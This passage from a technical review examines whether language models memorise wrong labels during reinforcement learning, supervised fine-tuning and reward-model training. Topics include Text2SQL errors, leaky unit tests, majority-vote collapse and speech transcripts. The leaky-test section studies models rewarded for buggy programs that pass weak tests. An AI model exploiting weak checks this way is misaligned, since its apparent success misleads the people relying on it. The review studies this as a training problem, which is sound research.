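They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. They tested the models on a benchmark of 498 questions, 161 of which an outside team had already corrected. Models trained on the original items scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected items. PGFC, the correction method that had failed on planted errors, gave no consistent improvement here either.

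This loss is at least as large as the one expected from planted errors. A straight line through the losses in Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs gives a loss of about 6 points when 62% of the labels are wrong. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and number of epochs all differ.

As with planted errors, a lower score on new questions does not establish memorisation. The models may have had fewer useful labels to learn from. Zhu and Kang could have tested this by training on the 228 items that needed no correction. Alternatively, the models may have learned the annotators' recurring mistakes, such as counting rows when the question asks about people. The 161 corrected benchmark questions could be used to check this with little extra work. If models trained on the original items give the benchmark's old, wrong answers more often than the other models do, they have learned a false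 rule that carries over to new questions.

Some memorisation is still likely. Training lasted ten epochs with 16 rollouts per question, so the model attempted each question 160 times. A wrong result that the model produces 1% of the time has an 80% chance of being rewarded at least once over those attempts.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Programming datasets usually check a solution by running it on a few examples. MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version called MBPP+ adds about 105. A wrong program that passes the three original tests will pass them every time the model writes it. Each such gap in the tests affects only one task, whereas the keyword flaw that Egashira and colleagues planted worked on every question.

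In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how such gaps affect training, having fixed the main comparisons and success criteria in advance. Zhang trained a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five otherwise identical runs used the extra tests.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. But on 292 tasks outside the training set, graded with extra tests, the models trained on the stricter reward scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Both groups scored higher than the untrained model.

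Only some of the inflated reward went to bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found real bugs in 47.6% of them (95% interval: 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. For example, one task asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference program used to produce the expected results has a bug, so the expected result for "Aaa" is 0 when it should be 1.

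The wrongly accepted programs were also concentrated on a few tasks, and 18 of the 250 test suites accounted for about half of them. Zhang could predict which tasks' tests would accept wrong programs by sampling 16 programs per task from the model before training and running both sets of tests on them. On the 77 tasks this check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

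An average over many tasks can hide damage this concentrated. Of the held-out tasks, 47 were known to be leaky. If accuracy fell by 4 points on each of these and stayed the same elsewhere, the overall average would fall by 0.64 points, which is within Zhang's interval. Zhang found a 1.6-point deficit on the 47 tasks, but five of them accounted for 60% of it, and the difference was in the opposite direction for a DeepSeek model.

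More importantly, these scores all come from held-out tasks, and memorisation would show up on the training tasks. Zhang found that the share of rewarded programs failing the extra tests on the training tasks stayed at about 15% throughout. The share also did not grow in longer runs of 800 steps with the DeepSeek model and a Llama model. The DeepSeek result is fairly solid, but the Llama experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

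Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models and found the same characteristic mistakes in some that the original tests accepted. Zhang concludes that training selects errors the model already makes and does not teach it new ones. This is probably right, but it doesn't rule out memorisation, because memorising an active wrong label means making an existing error more common.

The flat share doesn't rule it out either. When a group of rollouts contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, both kinds get the same reward. Both can therefore become more common as rejected programs become rarer, without any change in the ratio of correct to wrong programs among those accepted. On the leakiest tasks, about 95% of the accepted programs were already wrong, so the share had almost no room to rise. A better measure is the fraction of all the model's attempts that are wrong but accepted.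 For Llama, this fraction rose slightly by one of two estimates, mostly early in training.

Another of Zhang's results suggests that the leaks only slightly reduced the number of correct answers, even on the training tasks. Over all of training, 50.0% of the programs Qwen wrote when trained with the original tests passed both sets of tests, and 50.4% of those it wrote when trained with the extra tests passed the extra ones. If the entire difference came from the 77 leaky tasks, the pass rate on those tasks would differ by about 1.5 percentage points.

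The two findings are compatible if the model mostly learned wrong programs for tasks it would have failed anyway. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, all the reward went to programs that failed the extra tests. Training on such a task can replace a variety of wrong programs with a single wrong one that passes the three tests, without changing accuracy.

### Labels from the model's own majority vote

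Majority-vote training needs no answer key, because it uses the most common answer in a group of rollouts as the label and rewards every rollout that gives it. When that label is wrong, training reinforces the answer the model already gives most often, which makes the same wrong label more likely next time.

The method can still work well at first. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were. This can happen because wrong answers are often scattered. If two of eight rollouts agree on a wrong number and the other six give six different wrong numbers, the label is wrong but six of the eight rewards are correct. The advantage disappears as the model becomes more consistent. In another run they describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

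In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wrong votes cause the eventual collapse. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 17,400 mathematics questions for two epochs, with eight rollouts per question. One version of the training used correct labels, another used majority votes, and a third used majority votes but gave zero weight to any question whose majority vote didn't match the answer key.

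With plain majority votes as labels, accuracy rose and then fell sharply, and the share of correct labels began declining before accuracy did. Masking the wrong votes kept training stable. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a Phi-4-mini model and on logic puzzles. Rahman and colleagues also report that reward rose quickly in majority-vote training and performance later fell. Scores at the best checkpoint can hide this fall. By that measure, majority voting raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 14.7 to 32.0, compared with 41.1 for correct labels.

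The masking experiment is good evidence that wrong votes caused the collapse. The runs with and without masking had the same settings, except that masking stopped wrong votes from affecting the model, and the masked run did not collapse. However, the masked run also learned from fewer and easier questions at each step, and either difference might have made it more stable. A correct majority vote gives exactly the same rewards as an answer key, so the masked run was in effect ordinary training on questions that the model could already mostly answer. Masking an equal number of questions at random would have tested the effect of having fewer.

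Wang and colleagues corrected a limited number of wrong votes. Training still collapsed when they chose the votes at random, but choosing those that most distorted the advantages largely prevented the collapse. Suppose five of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are correct, the wrong label reverses the sign of every advantage. If the other three are also wrong, a correct label would have taught the model nothing from those rollouts, and the distortion is only half as large by their measure. This suggests that the most damaging votes are those that suppress a correct answer the model can already find.

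Masking also doesn't show whether the model learned separate wrong answers to separate questions or a single bias that affected all of them. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a clear case of such a bias, in which a Qwen3 model ended up answering "1" to practically every question. As the training reward rose, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. This is not memorisation, because the model would presumably also answer "1" to a question it had never trained on.

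*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) also gives a more general reason to doubt that wrong votes are memorised one at a time. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question came from that question's own gradient, and the rest came from the other questions. For 82% of the 76 questions studied whose majority answer was wrong, the update from the whole batch still increased the expected reward for correct answers. Unrelated errors push the weights in different directions and largely cancel, while the useful parts of the updates add up.

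This seems to conflict with the masking result, which implies that wrong votes should do little harm. The likely explanation is timing. Wilson and colleagues measured the alignment of errors on these questions at the start of training and after 10 and 20 steps, when the errors were about as unrelated as those from random rewards. Once a model starts to drift towards a common wrong answer such as "1", its errors probably share a direction and no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues found that flipping 30% of the verdicts at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Repeating the alignment measurement during a collapse would test this explanation.

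A model can get worse at particular questions even when there is no collapse. Gupta and Joshi report a study of majority-vote training in which models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it on 0.7%, yet their pass@1 did not fall. For example, suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 20% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, and that answer is wrong on the second question, its accuracy rises to 100% on the first question and falls to 0% on the second, so its average rises from 40% to 50%.

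### Which of these errors a model could memorise

None of the three main studies measured memorisation in Feldman and Zhang's sense. The table shows what each study measured and what it would have needed to measure this kind of memorisation.

| Source of error | On the next visit | Measured | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2SQL labels | The same wrong query | Accuracy on new questions | How often the model reproduces a wrong query's result, with and without that item in training |
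| Leaky tests | The same wrong programs pass | Accuracy on new tasks; share of accepted programs that fail the extra tests | How often the model writes such programs out of all attempts, with and without that task in training |
| Majority votes | A new vote, often for the same answer | Accuracy on new questions; share of correct labels | How often the model gives a question's wrong majority answer, with and without that question in training |

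The incorrect Text2SQL labels are the best candidates for memorisation, because they stayed the same for ten epochs and only 228 of the 600 training items were correct and could counteract them. The leaky tests also stayed the same, but they accept many different programs. To test for memorisation there, Zhang could have repaired the tests for a random half of the 77 leaky tasks and compared the two halves after training. Any general bad habit would affect both halves, so an excess of wrong programs on the unrepaired half would have to come from the rewards for those particular tasks.

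Majority-vote labels on a large dataset are the least likely to be memorised, since Wang and colleagues' models saw each question only twice. With a small dataset, training can return to each question many times, so each question's small contributions can add up. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model was trained on the AIME 2025 questions with labels that were nearly all wrong. Its answers to each question became almost completely consistent, and its accuracy fell to zero.

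Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, come closest to following this question by question. They used majority votes to train models on sets of up to 64 multiple-choice questions at once, and recorded when the probability of one answer to a question reached 95%. In the sets they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached this point, and no other answer later overtook the leading one on any of them.

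When two answers start with similar shares of the vote, chance in the first few votes can determine which one wins. If the model settles on B for a question in one run and D in another, its final answer must depend partly on what happened during training, not just on its initial tendencies. But votes on other questions also change the shared weights, so measuring how much of the final answer was memorised would still require a run without that question.

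## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning and reward models

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of its target text however unlikely that text was, whereas reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples. In the divisor example, supervised fine-tuning would eventually teach even the mistyped label 98, but RLVR practically never would. Both methods can teach the stored 8. We should therefore expect models to memorise fewer wrong labels under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, but still some.

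The source of the training text probably matters more than the choice between imitation and reward. In *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, the model writes several solutions, a verifier discards those that don't match the label, and the model then imitates the rest. On the divisor question, it would imitate the two solutions that end in 8 and ignore the five correct ones, whereas GRPO makes the correct ones less likely. If the label were 98, it would have nothing to imitate, so this form of supervised training filters out improbable labels just as GRPO does.

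Chaudhry found that mixing easy and hard questions, which had been reported to help in reinforcement learning, also helped with rejection sampling. The model trained on the mixed set scored 3.7 points higher than the one trained on the easy set, although the two runs also differed in their number of epochs. The GRPO results varied too much between seeds to confirm the effect.

### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

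In the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it with a rule changed in each. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions such as "north" during training and relative ones such as "left" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time. The table gives the share of games won or of navigation steps that were correct under the changed rule.

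| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

This contrast isn't evidence of memorisation in Feldman and Zhang's sense. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the capacity to produce near-exact copies of training examples, but they measure performance after the rules change. A model that still counts a king as 10 is applying its training rule to hands it has never seen, so it has generalised the wrong rule. In the text version of the navigation task, 1.3% is far below what random guessing among the permitted directions would give, so the model was probably still answering "north" when the task called for "left". Leaving a single route out of training would hardly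 have changed that.

The reinforcement learning runs also started from a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of its answers. Their experiment therefore compares more supervised fine-tuning with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that short training, uneven data and weak models explain part of the reported contrast. They trained Qwen3 base models to imitate about 20,000 long mathematics solutions by a larger model, all with correct answers, and tested the trained models on other subjects.

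After one epoch, the 14-billion-parameter model had improved a lot in mathematics but little elsewhere, as earlier studies had found. Over eight epochs, its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 41.8% to 28.3% and then rose to 63.3%. A researcher who stopped during the dip would have concluded that imitation doesn't generalise. When the model instead imitated human-written solutions of mixed quality, many with missing steps, its score on programming problems fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse even when trained on the good solutions.

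Repetition also helped, although one would normally expect it to cause memorisation. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000. The repeated solutions were correct and contained methods that the model could use elsewhere. Clear signs of overfitting appeared mainly in a run with 16 epochs and a high learning rate that never decreased.

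Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same questions. It reached 86.6% on MATH-500, compared with 95.1% when trained by imitation. They rightly warn against reading this as a general ranking of the two methods, partly because the runs used different amounts of compute. The imitation-trained model also learned from a stronger model's full reasoning, while the GRPO model learned only from scores on its own attempts.

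These results weaken the general claim more than they weaken Chu and colleagues' specific finding, because a model could transfer what it learned in mathematics to science and still fail to follow a changed rule.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical result suggesting that the difference may depend on how often each solution method appears in the training data. It analyses a simplified model that can solve a type of problem by any of K methods. Supervised training generalises to test problems that require a given method if that method has a probability of at least 1/log K in the training data, and fails if the probability is at most 1/K. With 100 methods, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. Reinforcement learning generalises in both cases, because it rewards every method that works and ends up with a balanced mixture. The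 result assumes that the reward identifies methods that work, which a reward based on a wrong label does not do.

Chu et al. and Ren et al. tested how well training on correct labels generalises to new tasks, and neither deliberately added wrong labels. A method could generalise well and still memorise every wrong label in its training data.

### The same wrong labels for both methods

In speech recognition, Kumar and colleagues gave supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same faulty labels. They transcribed 54 hours of telephone calls to banks with four sizes of the Whisper speech recogniser. They then trained another recogniser on each set of transcripts for five epochs, either to imitate the transcripts or with GRPO, using the transcripts to compute rewards. The table gives word error rates, which are the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words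 spoken. The first column shows the error rates of the training transcripts, and the others show those of the trained recognisers on separate test calls.

| Source of transcripts | Errors in transcripts | Supervised | GRPO | Supervised, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 | 22.8 |
| Whisper Small | 17.2 | 20.2 | 12.7 | 17.4 |
| Whisper Medium | 16.6 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
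| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 | 16.3 |
| Correct transcripts | 0 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.5 |

In all four cases, the supervised recogniser made more errors than its training transcripts contained, and the GRPO recogniser made fewer. With correct transcripts, supervised training was slightly better. GRPO's advantage therefore comes from how it handles errors in the transcripts.

Kumar and colleagues also traced individual wrong words. After supervised training, models copied almost 100% of them, compared with 68% after GRPO on transcripts with a single error and 27% on the worst ones. Up to 30% of rollouts already contained these words before training, so GRPO may have added very little on the worst transcripts, but it clearly made single errors more common.

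Supervised training also used a learning rate five times that of GRPO, and only GRPO had a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. With a lower learning rate or a KL penalty, the supervised model might have copied fewer errors. However, the same supervised settings worked well with correct transcripts, and the difference in learning rate seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

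The last column of the table shows a risk of combining the methods. After supervised training, the wrong words appeared in more than 95% of the rollouts, so all the attempts at a recording earned nearly the same reward and GRPO had little variation to select from. Supervised training had turned inactive wrong labels into active ones, and the later reinforcement learning couldn't undo this because it used the same labels.

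Correct labels in the second stage can repair much more. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a small OLMo model to imitate school mathematics solutions with planted errors. Its pass@2 on new questions averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted and 43.6% when every solution was correct. GRPO with the correct answer key then raised both versions to about 60%. These scores cover only new questions, so the model may still have given some of the planted answers to its training questions.

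Sampling can also filter out correct labels. Kumar and colleagues could not apply GRPO directly to Hindi, Hebrew, Vietnamese or Serbian recordings, because their recogniser had learned only English and wrote every attempt as English-like sounds in Latin letters. It could not sample the correct transcripts any more than it could sample wrong labels, so it needed a short supervised stage before GRPO.

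Reinforcement learning would probably resist errors in a mathematics answer key less well than the speech results suggest. A transcript with one wrong word still contains many correct words to reward, whereas a wrong final answer makes the whole label wrong. Two speech recognisers also tend to make different errors, while a language model may well make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, such as miscounting divisors. In the mathematics experiments by Rahman and colleagues, Llama fitted labels that were its own frequent mistakes nearly as fast as it fitted correct labels.

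The same comparison would be harder to design in mathematics. An answer key contains only "8", which is enough to compute a reward, but supervised training needs a written solution to imitate. If the experimenter collects solutions that end in 8 from the model itself, the supervised run becomes rejection sampling and gains the same protection as GRPO. If another model writes the solutions, the trained model also picks up that model's methods and style. A fair test would probably need both versions and a count of how often each trained model gives the wrong answers in the key.

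### How supervised models take up noise

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measures how much wrong labels harm supervised fine-tuning. The experiments cover three models and three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. For the review task, they measure accuracy after training with a share of the labels switched between positive and negative.

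| Labels switched | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

Even with 40% of the labels switched, most are right, so a model that had learned only the common pattern would still classify nearly all reviews correctly. The steep losses suggest that the models had started to fit individual switched labels, although unstable training could have the same effect. Typing errors in the reviews made almost no difference, even when 40% of the reviews contained them.

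Label noise harmed translation much less. When 40% of the French sentences were replaced with unrelated ones, Qwen2's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell only from 44.8 to 42.7. One explanation is that unrelated sentences share no pattern for the model to learn, whereas every switched review label pushes the model towards the only other possible answer.

Individual figures in this study are not very reliable. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the review labels switched than with none, and its question-answering score was 52.2 at 30% noise but 73.9 at 40%. The scores also come from new examples, so they are only indirect evidence of memorisation.

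How soon models memorise wrong labels seems to depend on whether the errors are artificial. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites an earlier finding that BERT first learns the general pattern, then plateaus, and only later memorises wrong labels. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) found this delay with simulated label errors in a name-recognition task, but models memorised real errors immediately.

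A likely reason is that real errors are partly predictable. If annotators often mistake a football club for the city it is named after, a model can learn this mistake and repeat it on sentences it never trained on. Some of this early "memorisation" is therefore probably the model learning a false rule. Randomly switched labels follow no rule, so the model can fit them only one by one.

### Noise in a learned reward model

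Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train a second model to judge the answers. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and this *reward model* learns to give the preferred one a higher score. If the scores are r⁺ for the preferred reply and r⁻ for the other, the usual model of the choice is

P(preferred reply wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻))

If a reward model scores one response a point higher than another, the predicted probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred is 73%. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices annotators recorded, including careless and mistaken ones. Because this is ordinary supervised training, it lacks the protection against memorising label noise that sampling gives in reinforcement learning.

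Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorisation in reward models almost exactly as Feldman and Zhang define it. They used two human preference datasets, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs of replies. For each dataset, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama reward model 25 times on different subsets, so that each pair was included in 20 runs and left out of 5.

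The models predicted most choices well either way, and strong memorisation was rare. Where it occurred, it often involved exceptions to a simple rule. The models had learned that longer replies and replies that comply with the request are usually better, and applied this to pairs they hadn't seen, so they had to memorise the cases where a person preferred a very short reply or a refusal. In the smaller collection, which contained replies from 21 language models, they also learned which of these models' styles people liked and memorised the cases where a person preferred a less popular model's reply.

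The memorised choices were not necessarily wrong. A one-word reply is sometimes the best one, and then memorising the exception is useful, as it was for Feldman and Zhang's unusual images. But a mistaken choice of a worse, shorter reply would conflict with the same rule, and the reward model would have to memorise it in the same way.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found more memorisation where people had a strong preference. They consider this a waste of capacity, since an ideal reward model would memorise the difficult cases. This is debatable because, when two replies are nearly equal or users disagree about politics, the recorded choice may be a poor predictor of what anyone else would prefer, and memorising it would mean memorising noise.

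In the smaller collection, the finding may partly reflect the training method, which used the strength of each preference directly. The pattern was similar in the larger collection, where the reward model was not given preference strengths, so the method can't be the whole explanation. But each estimate of performance without a given pair uses only five runs, and the links with length or style are correlations.

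### How a policy inherits errors it never saw

Suppose an annotator judging replies to the divisor question prefers a friendly, detailed explanation that wrongly arrives at 8 over a bare "9". A reward model that only memorises this choice will do little harm unless the policy later gets the same question and writes something similar. If the reward model instead learns that detailed explanations are better, it will also favour a long, wrong count of the divisors of 100 over a short, correct one. The policy then learns to give wrong answers about 100, although no annotator judged an answer to that question.

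The policy can also memorise the reward model's mistakes. A fixed reward model always gives the same score to a given prompt and reply, so a scoring error on a repeated prompt acts much like a stored wrong label. GRPO can magnify small errors. With a reward of 0 or 1, eight equally good answers all receive the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, but a learned reward model will rarely score them exactly alike. If seven answers receive 0.50 and one receives 0.51, dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones.

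Some evidence suggests that the second stage weakens what the reward model learned. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a study of how to detect whether a developer has trained on private documents, found that planted preferences appeared strongly in the reward model but only weakly in the final policy. Detecting them in the policy required combining results from many queries and several trained models.

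The same study hid random strings in documents and checked whether reinforcement learning had made them more probable. The test scored 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, and *Behavioral Canaries* concludes that reinforcement learning does not cause verbatim memorisation. This result is expected for strings that no rollout would ever contain, but it does not show whether the policy memorised answers it could already produce.

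*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter et al., 2025) tracked training examples through each stage of preference training. The final policy was much less likely to reproduce examples used for the reward model or for reinforcement learning than if it had trained on them directly. But most examples memorised in the initial supervised stage stayed memorised. This agrees with the speech results, where GRPO removed only part of what the model had learned by imitation. Learning directly from the preferred replies, without a separate reward model, led to more copying.

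Tests that look for copied text may make reinforcement learning look safer than it is. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, studied whether one can tell which questions a model was trained on. After RLVR, the model's behaviour on those questions could change without a matching rise in the evidence from text probabilities. The reward there did not depend on the wording of the reference solution, so it did not encourage the model to make that wording more likely. A fair comparison with supervised training would count how often each model gives the wrong answer stored as the label, however the model words it.

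Measuring memorisation when there is a reward model takes two comparisons. Retraining the reward model without a mistaken preference, then repeating the reinforcement learning, would measure how much of the policy's error came from that preference. Keeping the reward model fixed and leaving the prompt out of reinforcement learning would measure how much the policy itself had memorised.

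## What training and validation curves show

Most people who run RLVR watch two curves: average reward on the training questions and accuracy on a separate validation set. Because these curves don't record individual answers, they can't directly show that the model has memorised a wrong label. But anyone who knows the noise rate can use the reward to calculate the minimum rate at which the model gives the stored wrong answers.

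### The highest reward without wrong labels

Let c be the share of rollouts on correctly labelled questions that earn the reward, and let w be the share of rollouts on mislabelled questions that end in the stored wrong answer. With a noise rate of ρ, the average reward is

r = (1 − ρ)c + ρw

If the model never gave a stored wrong answer, w would be 0 and the reward could not exceed 1 − ρ. Any reward above that level must come from wrong labels. Since c is at most 1,

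w ≥ (r − (1 − ρ)) / ρ

If half the labels are wrong and the mean reward reaches 0.8, the model must give the wrong label in at least 60% of its rollouts on the mislabelled questions. If it gets only 90% of the correctly labelled questions right, the figure rises to 70%.

A reward at or below 1 − ρ doesn't rule out memorisation. With half the labels wrong, a model would get a reward of 0.5 if it answered every correctly labelled question correctly and never gave a wrong label, but also if it answered 60% of the correctly labelled questions correctly and gave the wrong label on 40% of the others.

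The bound is least useful at the low noise rates that careful developers hope for. With 10% of the labels wrong, it gives no information until the average reward passes 0.9, and many runs on large datasets never reach that level. Suppose the average reward is 0.75. If c, the share of rollouts rewarded on correctly labelled questions, is 77%, the model must be giving the wrong label on 57% of its rollouts on the mislabelled questions. If c is 83%, that figure is only 3%. A trainer would need to know c very accurately to learn much from the average reward.

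If 16.4% of the planted labels were actually right, as in the dataset Zhu and Kang cleaned, the bound in the first example would drop from 60% to 52%. The reward should be an average over a whole epoch, because the share of wrong labels in a batch of 64 questions can easily differ from the overall share by six percentage points. Trainers who discard groups with equal rewards should calculate the average first.

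A high w alone does not establish memorisation, because the model may have given the wrong answers before training or learned them from other questions.

### Reward curves on wrong labels

In Zhu and Kang's run with only wrong labels, ρ is 1, so the reward equals w. Averaged over training, the reward was 149% higher than in the run with correct labels. The entropy of the model's word choices, a measure of how varied they are, was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang describe this as a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns rewards for answers it already tends to give and stops exploring others.

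The curves fit this account but don't test it very well. The model had got these questions wrong, and the labels were its own wrong answers, so the wrong labels probably earned more reward than the correct ones from the first step. The lower entropy may have the same cause. If a model rarely reaches the right answer to a hard question, most of its groups of sampled answers receive no reward and provide no training signal, so its output stays varied. Showing that the model learned the labels would require measuring how far the reward rose from its starting level.

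Rahman and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in Qwen, whose reward fell as they replaced more labels. Their questions ranged from hard to easy for the model, but on average it already solved them about half the time, so before training it was usually more likely to produce the right label than the wrong one. Reward on noisy labels can therefore be higher or lower than reward on clean labels, depending on how the experimenters chose the questions. A lower reward could mean that Qwen was not learning the wrong labels, or that it was learning them but had started from a lower reward.

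Llama is the clearer case, because its reward hardly changed with the noise rate. With 90% of the labels wrong, a model that never gave a wrong label could earn a reward of at most 0.1. To earn 0.6, for example, a model would have to give the wrong label in at least 56% of its rollouts on mislabelled questions.

### Early improvement on mislabelled questions

Experimenters who deliberately mislabel questions know the right answers, so they can plot true accuracy on those questions. Yang and colleagues did this for Qwen3-4B-Base trained with half of the labels wrong. They counted a question as solved if the model's most common answer was correct.

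Accuracy on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions rose together at first. Yang and colleagues explain this by shared weights, which let training on one question improve answers to others. Later, accuracy on the correctly labelled questions kept rising, and accuracy on the mislabelled ones fell behind. In a run with active wrong labels, accuracy passed 60% during the early phase and then levelled off near that level.

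The model probably starts to learn the wrong labels before the curves diverge, because the majority answer can stay the same while the share of rollouts giving each answer changes. In the divisor example, the model gives 9 in about 62% of its rollouts and 8, the wrong label, in 25%. If training lowered the share of 9 to 46% and raised the share of 8 to 42%, the majority answer would still be 9 and the curve would not move.

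Online Label Refinement, a label-correction method by Yang and colleagues, provides better evidence that wrong labels caused the plateau. After a few epochs, the method replaces a question's label with the model's current majority answer if that answer's share of the rollouts has been growing and it was also the most frequent majority answer in earlier epochs. With this correction, accuracy rose from about 60% to over 80%, and the replacement labels were correct more than 90% of the time. The questions and the training algorithm did not change, so the old labels must have been limiting accuracy.

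The method probably can't undo memorisation that has already happened. A wrong label that the model is memorising also has a growing share of the rollouts and a consistent history, so it meets both conditions. Once it becomes the majority answer, replacing the stored label with the majority answer changes nothing. The correction has to happen while the right answer is still more common in the rollouts than the wrong label.

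With a real answer key, whose errors stay fixed during training, the curves might part at a different time.

Validation curves show a similar early rise. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, average benchmark accuracy kept rising until about step 600 with correct labels, but peaked near step 200 with only wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, AIME scores showed signs of collapse after step 400 under every algorithm they tried.

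A third run, which rewarded only the answer format, improved quickly and then stayed level. This is weak evidence that long training is harmless without wrong labels. Once nearly every answer has the required format, nearly every rollout gets the same reward and the model practically stops changing, while a run with wrong labels keeps changing for much longer.

### Overfitting with correct labels

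Training accuracy can rise above validation accuracy even when the labels are correct. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the training questions of MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 also comes from. Training and validation accuracy improved together for five epochs. Over the next fifteen, the success rate on the training questions rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near 72%.

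The extra training success probably comes from learning particular questions, although Chen and colleagues did not compare runs with and without a given question. Fitting the correct labels added 8.4 points in this study, about as much as fitting wrong labels could add at a moderate noise rate. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a model that went from never giving those answers to always giving them would add ten points to the average reward. A trainer who sees reward rise while validation accuracy stays flat therefore can't tell from this alone whether the model is memorising errors.

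The training success rate was below validation accuracy at epoch 5 and above it by epoch 20. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, so only the curves' changes over time are worth comparing, not their heights.

Long training also reduced the range of problems the model could solve. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Zhu and Kang found that a model trained on wrong labels had a lower pass@k than the untrained model. Some of that loss may be a normal effect of long training, since training on correct labels can cause a similar loss.

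Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to how quickly pass@k reaches its maximum. A model that solves a question one time in eight will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that question can't raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's output and so reduce its chance of solving other questions. They conclude that most updates in ordinary RLVR don't extend the range of problems the model can solve.

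This is a little too strong, because one success in eight rollouts may just be luck. If the true success rate is 0.1%, pass@256 is only about 23%, and further training on the question could still help a lot.

Chen and colleagues propose shifting training towards questions that the model has rarely or never solved. If the answer key is faulty, this might focus much of the training on the worst labels, because a question with an inactive wrong label looks unsolved however well the model answers it.

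### Overfitting in the weights

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for overfitting in the structure of the weight changes. They used GRPO to train a Qwen and a Llama model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Every ten steps, they reduced the total change in each weight matrix since the start of training to its largest component, a *rank-1* matrix (the product of one column of numbers and one row), and continued training from the simplified weights.

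Training reward was clearly lower than with ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. Ye and colleagues infer that the discarded components mainly raised reward on the training set, and call this *implicit reward overfitting*.

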